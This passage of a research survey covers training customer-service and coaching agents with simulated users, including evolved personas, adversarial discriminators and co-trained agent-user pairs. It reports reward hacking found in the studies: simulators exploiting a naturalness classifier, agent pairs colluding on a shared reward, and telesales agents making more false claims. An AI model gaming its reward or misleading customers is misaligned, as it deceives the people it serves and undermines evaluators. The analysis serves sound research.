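Suh and colleagues took their role-playing prompt, scoring instructions and study design from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which had reported much better results with people. *CollabLLM* scored each of the agent's replies by simulating how the conversation might continue and how well it would turn out. This can reward a clarifying question that only helps several turns later. In a study with 201 people, the trained agent raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

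The results do not necessarily conflict, because the two teams trained different models with different rewards. CollabLLM's reward also covered task success and conversation length. Its human study compared the trained agent with versions without this training, so it supports the method as a whole. The study cannot separate the simulator's contribution from the reward's, or show whether a more realistic simulator would have helped more.

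*Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes AMIE, Google's medical agent. In training, AMIE talked to simulated patients, a critic model commented on the consultation, and AMIE tried again. The improved consultations became training data, along with medical questions and transcripts of real consultations.

In a randomised study using 159 scenarios, actors playing patients held text consultations with 20 primary care physicians and with AMIE, an agent that had practised partly on simulated patients. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Such an agent can therefore do well with people, but the study did not test a version trained without the simulated consultations, so it cannot show how much they contributed. The physicians were also at a disadvantage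 because they rarely consult by text chat. The actors were following scenarios rather than describing their own illnesses.

### Evolving the simulated people

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* takes the second approach, searching for better instructions. In its method, Persona Policies, evolution acts on a short Python program that writes personas. The program contains a list of traits, initially terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity, and the prompts that turn them into people. It works in two steps:

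1. For a given task, a language model proposes a whole group of personas together and decides which traits each one has. Planning them together helps to make them different.
2. The model expands each persona into instructions of 150 to 250 words, which the program adds to the simulator's usual brief. The customer's goal and facts stay the same.

Another language model mutates the program by rewriting its code, using the program's scores and a written critique of the most and least human-like conversations.

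Fitness depends on 19 features of the user's messages. Eight describe style, such as message length and politeness. Three describe how the user gives information, five describe how the user handles uncertainty, and three describe how the user reacts to errors. All are measured using simple counts and word lists.

The first part of the fitness score is human-likeness. A classifier learns from these features to distinguish real users from the standard simulator, and the program scores the average probability of "human" that its personas receive. On its own, this would favour a program that wrote the same convincing person every time. The second part, coverage, therefore compares the whole group of personas with the range of real users:

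$$\text{coverage} = \max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{D_{\text{people}}+D_{\text{personas}}}{2\,D_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

Here $D_{\text{people}}$ is the average distance from a real user to the nearest persona, $D_{\text{personas}}$ is the average distance from a persona to the nearest real user, and $D_{\text{ref}}$ is the average distance between two real users. Ten identical, average personas would have a small $D_{\text{personas}}$ but a large $D_{\text{people}}$. Personas far from any real user would increase $D_{\text{personas}}$. Fitness is a weighted average of human-likeness and coverage, with more weight on coverage as the search moves from 5 personas per task to 8 and then 10.

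Like Digital Red Queen, the search keeps an archive of the best solution in each group. It groups programs by human-likeness and coverage, so a program that writes varied but less convincing people can survive and pass on its variety.

The table shows results for retail tasks from τ²-bench, with Qwen3-Next playing the user.

| Source of the users | Human-likeness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.95 | 0.61 |
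| Standard simulator | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Program before evolution | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Program after evolution | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Real people score only 0.61 for coverage because there were only three per task, too few to cover the full range. Most of the improvement came from evolution, since the same program scored poorly before evolving. The starting traits mattered little. When evolution began with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users instead, it still produced difficult ones and scored at least as well.

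Some of the evolved instructions told the simulated user to leave the order number out of the first message, or to answer only one question at a time. A shop agent that began by asking for five facts at once would get little information from such a user.

Sixteen annotators also judged retail conversations, this time with DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the simulated users. Without knowing which users were simulated, they judged the evolved ones to be human 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real people (80.0%), compared with 46.5% for the standard simulator.

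### Agents trained with evolved personas

To test whether these personas make better training partners, the researchers gave two copies of Gemma-4-31B the same amount of training on successful customer-service conversations. One copy's training data contained only conversations with the standard simulator, while the other's was a mixture that included conversations with evolved personas. Thirty-six people then held 239 chats with the two agents, without knowing which was which.

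| Measure | Standard simulator only | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| User thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
| Agent took an unwanted action | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The reported 23% improvement in task success is relative, and the absolute difference is about seven percentage points. With roughly 120 chats per agent, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. An analysis that compared the agents within each task found a larger effect, about twice the odds of success. The fall in unwanted actions is more striking but also uncertain. The study is encouraging but much less conclusive than the 283-person comparison.

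The interface may also have favoured the agent trained with evolved personas. It revealed the customer's details gradually and showed cards suggesting what to say or how the customer might feel. This kept participants from giving every detail at the start, but it also made them behave more like the evolved personas, which hold information back.

### How personas could exploit the classifier

Evolved personas can exploit the classifier just as agents exploit simulated users. The classifier was trained only to distinguish people from the standard simulator, so a new kind of user may resemble neither and still be classified as human. In one version of the classifier, three measures of message length accounted for about two thirds of total feature importance. A program could therefore raise its users' scores considerably by making them write short messages of uneven length, whatever the content.

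The coverage score is meant to guard against this risk by penalising personas that drift away from real users, but it can only detect drift in the same 19 features. If real customers change their minds for sensible reasons and simulated ones do so at random, the features may look identical.

Results on WildChat tasks suggest that the classifier can overestimate how human-like simulated users are. The evolved users scored 0.990 for human-likeness, and real people scored 0.989. But in a direct comparison of average behaviour, the evolved users were only 49.7% similar to people, while one group of real people was 81.4% similar to another. The evolved users gave information and handled uncertainty less like people than the standard simulator did.

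Another experiment replaced the 19 features with sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The embeddings separated people from every simulator so sharply that the coverage formula stopped working. The researchers then dropped $D_{\text{personas}}$, the part that penalises unrealistic personas. Evolution still improved the scores, but the sharp separation means that the simulators still differed from people in ways the original features had missed.

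The annotators' judgments are evidence that the personas did more than fool the classifier. But Shi and colleagues had found that training with the most convincing simulator does not necessarily produce the best agent.

### Retraining the classifier

A developer can make the classifier harder to exploit by retraining it whenever the simulator changes. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, did this for a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Several of them work for Slingshot AI, which makes it. They first trained a simulator on up to 160,000 real sessions, then repeated these steps three times:

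1. The simulator holds new conversations with chatbots.
2. A new classifier, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish these from real sessions. After each user message, it gives a probability $p_t$ that the user is real.
3. The program finds the messages that did most to give the simulator away, and has the simulator write eight alternatives to each.
4. Training makes the more convincing alternatives more likely and the less convincing ones less likely.

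A message's reward is the change it causes in the log-odds that the user is real:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

If a message lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its reward is −1.39. The program trains only on pairs where the better message has a positive reward and the worse one a negative one.

This is adversarial training, because the discriminator learns to detect flaws in the simulator and the simulator learns to avoid detection. A strategy that worked against the last discriminator may fail against the next one. Zhu and colleagues think working in separate rounds naturally prevents the simulator from exploiting the discriminator. The rounds probably limit this exploitation, but a flaw that no discriminator detects can still persist.

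After three rounds, the simulator was much harder for discriminators to detect. Ten turns into a conversation, the correlation between their predictions and the true labels had fallen from 0.80 to 0.34. Team members comparing a real and a simulated session side by side identified the real one 55% of the time, down from 67%. With only 100 pairs per simulator, the 55% could be the result of guessing.

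For selecting agents, it matters more whether the simulator ranks them as real users would. Zhu and colleagues compared 14 chatbot versions by how often each made mistakes that GPT-5 could identify, such as handling a user's distress badly. The correlation between mistake rates with simulated and real users was 0.53 before adversarial training, 0.82 after two rounds and 0.78 after three. If the normal model held, keeping the quarter of agents ranked highest by the simulator would improve average quality by about 0.67 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.53 and 1.04 at 0.82.

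These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 14 versions. An ordinary Llama model playing the user reached 0.63, higher than the simulator fitted to real sessions had reached before adversarial training. GPT-5 looked for mistakes in both the real and simulated conversations, so any consistent errors it made could have raised the correlations. Zhu and colleagues did not train an agent with their simulator.

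### Calibrated simulators

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* uses "calibrated" for a simulator that has learned to behave more like people, and explains mathematically why this should matter more in long conversations. Let $\delta_i$ measure how differently the simulator and a real user would respond at turn $i$. In a conversation of $H$ turns, the gap between an agent's total reward with people and with the simulator is at most

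$$R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one turn. An early error counts more because every later turn builds on it. If the error is the same at every turn, the sum is 15 times that error for five turns and 55 times for ten. This is an upper limit, and the real gap may be much smaller. It also assumes a reward at every turn. If the agent is rewarded only at the end, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns.

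In the experiments, the reward came only at the end. The researchers trained a small agent, Gemma-3-4B, to help edit documents and teach mathematics.

| Training | Editing score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Uncalibrated simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the uncalibrated simulator made the agent worse at editing than it was before training, and calibration prevented this. In mathematics, the two simulators gave similar results, given the variation between runs. The researchers describe the calibrated simulator as aligned with people, but it learned from conversations in which a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, played the user. The experiment therefore shows that changing the simulator can fix the training, but not that human data would.

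*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely a simulator's dialogue resembles people's, from outcome calibration, which is whether agents succeed and fail with it as they do with people. For example, a simulated customer could make realistic typing errors but still be much easier to serve than a real customer.

*MIMESIS* tests outcomes on τ-bench with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations when one of three leading general-purpose models played the customer, and in 63.6% with people. With simulators built for the purpose, its success rate came within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, Zhou and colleagues had measured the same 63.6% with people when GPT-5.2 was the agent. If the figure comes from their study, part of the difference may be due to the newer agent, in which case a simulator that matched 63.6% would be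 too difficult a customer.

The MIMESIS simulator learned from real users' messages and from people's own accounts of why they had sent them. Reinforcement learning then trained it to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify a request. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across nine unfamiliar simulators, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with each of the nine. But all nine simulators were language models. Suh and colleagues' role-playing agent had also improved with an unfamiliar simulator, by 12 points, yet people did not prefer it.

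## Training agents and simulated users together, 2026

A simulated user fitted to human behaviour usually stays the same while an agent trains with it. As the agent improves, requests that were hard at first become easy, and the agent learns less from them. In 2026, several research groups tried changing the simulated users during training as well.

### Why a fixed simulator stops teaching

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization, in which the agent learns only from differences in score between conversations with the same starting point. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the scores have a variance of $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time and about 0.05 when it succeeds 95% of the time. An agent that always succeeds or always fails learns nothing, because all its conversations get the same score.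 Co-evolving populations stall in the same way when one side wins every contest.

An agent can also learn a narrow strategy that succeeds with one simulator but does badly with other simulators and with people. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the tendency of a language model to give a few typical responses, which allows an agent to succeed with a strategy that suits only those responses.

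Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, derive a formula for the loss. Let $R$ be the reward for a conversation and $w$ how many times as likely that conversation is with new partners as with the training partner. Then

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{new}} = \operatorname{Cov}(R,\ 1-w)$$

where the left side is the drop in average reward, and the covariance is taken over conversations with the training partner. Suppose 80% of simulated customers answer the shop agent's demand for five facts, but only 30% of real ones do, and the agent succeeds only when it gets an answer. Successful conversations are then 0.375 times as likely with real customers. The formula gives 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5, which is the drop from 80% to 30%.

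Agents trained with a frozen simulator can still learn skills that carry over to other simulators. *MIMESIS* kept its simulator fixed throughout training, and its agents improved with unfamiliar simulators.

### Users that win by refusing

Rewarding the simulated user whenever the agent fails is one way to keep the agent challenged. This works in StarCraft, where the rules determine who has won. In a sales call, however, the customer decides whether the agent succeeds, so a simulated customer can earn the highest possible reward by refusing everything. The agent then scores zero whatever it says.

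*SEAD* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the Chinese company Meituan that phones restaurant owners and tries to persuade them to join a promotion. When the researchers trained the simulated owner on the outcomes of the calls, it began to accept or hang up arbitrarily.

Rewarding the owner for a 50% success rate does not help, because the owner can produce that rate by deciding at random. The scores then vary for reasons unrelated to what the agent said, so training on them mostly adds noise.

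### SEAD: adapting the choice of users

SEAD gives the two jobs of the simulated user to separate components. A profile generator chooses what kind of owner the agent will call, and a frozen language model plays that owner. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator draws a profile with starting levels of cooperation, emotion and trust, which allow 120 combinations. It adds behaviours found in more than 100,000 real conversations, such as asking whether the caller is an AI.
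2. The frozen model plays the owner and adjusts the three levels as the agent does well or badly.
3. The agent earns 1 if the owner agrees to the promotion and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning updates it.
4. The program calculates the agent's success rate $c$ with each combination and draws new profiles with a probability proportional to $1-|c-0.5|$.

The adaptive part can make a call harder only by choosing a different starting point, so it cannot make the owner hang up after a good answer. Zong and colleagues therefore classify SEAD as co-evolution between an agent and its tasks, not between two agents.

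The preference for balanced difficulty is mild. A profile where the agent always succeeds still gets half the weight of one where it succeeds half the time.

Dai and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. GPT-5.1 rated how human the simulated owners seemed.

| Version | Agent's success rate | Human-likeness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner trained as an opponent | 35.2% | 3.3 |
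| Frozen owner, no profile sampling | 47.7% | – |
| Frozen owner, structured profiles | 50.2% | 4.7 |
| Full SEAD | 52.0% | 4.7 |

The agent succeeded in 38.7% of calls before training and did worse after training against an opponent. This is good evidence against training the owner on outcomes. The evidence for adapting the profiles is weaker, because most of the improvement came from training with a frozen owner. Adjusting the difficulty added only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance if each version made about 1,000 test calls.

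Freezing the owner also leaves its quirks in place for the agent to exploit. Dai and colleagues don't describe any test with a different simulator or with people.

### Two models that learn together

A simulated user that also learns needs a reward it cannot earn just by refusing. Long, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, train a health coach together with its client. A judge model scores each of the coach's replies from 1 to 5 on empathy and on two skills for encouraging change. The program compares alternative replies, including their effect on later turns, and trains the coach to prefer one reply over another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on one. It reverses this preference for the client, favouring messages that lead the coach to respond worse.

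The judge scores the coach's skill, not whether the client agrees to change, so the client gains nothing by refusing if the coach handles the refusal well. As the coach learns to deal with one kind of resistance, the client has to find another. Long and colleagues report that this produces better coaching than one-sided training.

In IB-RL, Wang and colleagues at a ByteDance company trained an agent to sell cars by phone. A call succeeds if the customer accepts a follow-up contact on the messaging app WeChat. The sales agent's reward depends mainly on this outcome, while the customer's depends on behaving realistically and making sensible decisions, so neither side gets a reward for making the other fail. DeepSeek V4 Pro judges both.

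Both models start from about 50,000 real calls, and training penalises them for moving far from that starting point. Several other measures keep the process stable:

- Each model learns only from its own words and its own reward. The program also compares each reward only with others for the same role.
- In 20% of cases the sales agent faces an earlier version of the customer, and in 10% the customer faces an earlier version of the sales agent.
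- The customer changes more slowly, with half as many updates and a tenth of the learning rate.

For the final test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers from new profiles, and each sales agent called every customer three times. The published results give the shares of customers with whom an agent succeeded on at least one, at least two and all three calls. The average success rate per call is the sum of these shares divided by three.

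| Partner in training | At least one success in three calls | Success per call | False-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only recorded calls | 62.8% | 29.9% | 2.5% |
| Fixed customer based on recorded calls | 78.8% | 42.9% | 13.5% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% | 9.9% |
| Three fixed language models | 64.2% | 31.5% | 8.5% |
| Customer that also learned | 89.6% | 58.9% | 8.5% |

Joint training scored about six points per call higher than training with the best fixed partner. It also produced a rate of false claims more than three times that of the agent that had only imitated recorded calls. In a smaller version of the agent, the rate rose from 10.3% to 28.6%. The emphasis on winning the customer's contact may explain the increase, since training with fixed partners also raised the rate in the larger agent.

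Training with three fixed partners worked surprisingly badly, given that varied partners had helped agents in earlier work. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from two of the partner models interfered with what it learned from the third. The result suggests that adding partners does not always help, but it comes from only one combination of models.

Without the earlier versions and the slower customer updates, training broke down after about 25 rounds. The sales agent began to repeat stock phrases, and its reward did not recover. Wang and colleagues removed both safeguards at once, so it is unclear whether both are necessary.

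### EAU: a supervising agent that edits the training

SEAD and IB-RL change the simulated user according to fixed rules. *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent instead, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 5. It periodically reads the transcripts, rewards and training statistics. It can then edit the simulated user, rewards, conversation length or learning settings while training continues, or restart training.

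With probability $\varepsilon$, explicit rules determine the simulated user's replies, for example revealing one fact when the agent asks a matching question. Otherwise a language model generates them. The rules give the supervisor precise control over what the user reveals, while the language model provides more varied wording.

The supervisor has instructions to improve the training and keeps notes for later runs, but it receives no reward. The learning agent earns rewards for completing the task and sometimes for intermediate steps, which the supervisor can add or revise. To stop the supervisor from making training too hard too soon, a program rejects changes that raise the difficulty unless the agent's recent success rate is at least 80%.

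The largest gains came on ColBench, where an agent must write a Python function from an incomplete request and can ask the user for missing details. GPT-4o mini played the user in the tests, and the tests did not influence the supervisor's decisions. The table shows the share of tasks solved by a small agent, Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Language-model user | 20.0% |
| Rule-based user | 17.7% |
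| Equal mixture of the two | 21.3% |
| Supervisor with only a general instruction | 20.7% |
| InfoPO, the best earlier method | 43.9% |
| Full EAU | 60.0% |

The mixture alone made almost no difference, so it cannot explain the jump to 60.0%. It also stayed at one half in both runs that Cai and colleagues analysed in detail, so those runs provide no evidence that adapting the mixture helps.

The record of changes shows how easily a supervisor can make a simulated user worse. Allowing three facts per reply instead of one led the user to give away the reference solution. Having the user volunteer facts more often raised the success rate, but the share of turns in which the agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The supervisor reversed both changes. One of its clearer successes was fixing a counter that had failed to count some of the agent's questions and left 41% of conversations deadlocked.

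EAU could use up to five runs, and Cai and colleagues did not give the other methods the same total computing budget. On τ²-bench, the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%. The evidence supports closely supervising training as a whole, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from evolving the user.

### Hard users that are still fair

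A developer who makes simulated users more difficult needs to know whether the agent failed or the user made success impossible. The October 2026 study *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* offers a way to check. Its method, StressSim, searches for difficult users while the agent stays fixed, so it tests agents rather than training them together with the users.

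StressSim evolves the instructions that tell a simulated user how to plan each turn, while the user's goal stays fixed. A language model rewrites the most effective instructions after reading where the agent failed and where the user broke the rules. The search then keeps the best old and new versions. It uses 20 conversations per task.

A conversation is valid only if the simulated user communicates every fact the agent needs, seems natural, is consistent, tries to make progress, avoids excessive repetition and pursues the assigned goal. Judge models check these conditions. A user who refuses everything would fail several of them.

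The score for a conversation is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j \;-\; 5\,(1-C)$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed part $j$ of the task and $C$ is 1 if the conversation was valid. The first term can vary by only one point. Instructions that produce invalid conversations more than a fifth of the time therefore always score worse, on average, than instructions that never do.

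Two people checked 100 conversations. The judge's overall verdicts agreed well with theirs (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 and 0.84), but agreement on whether the user had supplied all the facts was as low as 0.34 with one of them. In most of these errors, the judge rejected conversations that people accepted.

On τ-bench's retail tasks, the evolved users reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's success rate from 58.8% to 38.4%, and its chance of succeeding four times in a row from 32.0% to 10.0%. Their common tactics included holding back a condition until later and changing the request just before confirming it. Real customers do these things too, but the evolved users represent difficult cases for one agent rather than typical customers.

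The search does not always find the hardest fair user. On MultiWOZ, the evolved user and a hand-written user who asked for unavailable services were both almost always valid. The evolved user cut the agent's chance of four successes in a row from 91.6% to 62.0%, while the hand-written user cut the same agent's chance to 16.0%.

Instructions evolved against two smaller models had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a search against GPT-5.6 Sol itself found weaknesses. Developers who trained an agent on these simulated users would probably have to repeat the search as the agent improved.

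### Habits that suit only one partner

In joint training, the agent no longer learns against a fixed simulated user, but the two can still settle into habits that work only with each other. The risk is greatest when they share a reward. When Wang and colleagues gave both sides the same reward in one version of the telesales experiment, the pair learned to raise it without making more real sales. Only 38.0% of the test customers agreed in at least one of three calls, far fewer than before reinforcement learning, and the false-claim rate was 23.9%. Language drift has a similar cause.

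Wang and colleagues also trained pairs to play the negotiation game from *Deal or No Deal?*, with each agent earning its own points. The table shows how often agents with nine billion weights reached a deal.

| Agent | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a fixed Qwen model | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Trained with fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
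| First jointly trained agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Second jointly trained agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The jointly trained agents reached a deal with each other 97.4% of the time, but only about 71% of the time with copies of themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to habits specific to the pair. They also cite poor results with copies as evidence that agents trained with fixed partners had exploited those partners.

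A copy is an unusual partner, though, because both sides may make the same demands. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no training on the game, reached a deal with itself only 75.3% of the time. The results with other models are therefore more informative. The agent trained with a fixed Qwen model did much worse with both other models. But the agent trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better with GLM-5.2 than with its training partner, so training with a fixed partner does not always produce an agent that fails with others.

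The jointly trained agents did better than the others with unfamiliar partners, so any habits they shared did not stop them from learning transferable skills. Their advantage was smaller in points than in deals. With GLM-5.2, counting failed negotiations as zero, they averaged 56% and 63% of the points they would have earned by taking every item, compared with 52% for the agent trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

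Rewarding the simulated user for realism reduces the pair's incentive to collude, but the user can exploit that reward too. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained against a fixed naturalness classifier reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages and ending conversations in fewer turns. The remedy, as in *DIAL*, was to keep retraining the classifier. IB-RL's simulated customers also learned from a fixed judge and could drift in a similar way, so the test with GPT-5.5 as the customer is essential.

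Progress within the pair can also be hard to interpret. During joint training, the sales agent's success with a frozen customer rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the agent was adapting to its changing partner, but forgetting or cycling would produce the same pattern. Only the tests outside the pair show that the agent had improved overall.

### Comparing the designs

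The table compares what changes in each design, what limits unrealistic behaviour by the simulated users, and what part people played in the evaluation.

| Design | What changes | Limits on unrealistic users | Role of people in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAD (Dai and colleagues) | Agent and choice of user profiles | Frozen user model, behaviours from real calls | None |
| IB-RL (Wang and colleagues) | Agent and customer model | Start from real calls, reward for realism | Checked 200 transcripts |
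| EAU (Cai and colleagues) | Agent, user settings and rewards | Limits on changes, supervisor's judgement | None |
| Health coaching (Long and colleagues) | Coach and client model | Client stays close to its initial version | Checked the judge's preferences |
| StressSim | Only the user's instructions | Validity checks by judge models | Checked 100 conversations |
| Population co-training (Yu and colleagues) | Agent and several simulators | Variety among simulators | Used the trained agents |

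Among these designs, population co-training has the most direct evidence of a benefit for people. Yu and colleagues trained an agent with several simulators that also learned. This raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14% compared with training on a single fixed simulator, and they found a similar gain in a study with people.

They also tried varying the replies of a frozen simulator. The simulator generates several possible replies with probabilities, and the program draws one. This gave gains of up to 9%. If the two maximum figures are comparable, more than half of the benefit came from variety, without training the simulated users. The online shop could try this first, since it avoids the cost and instability of training a second model.
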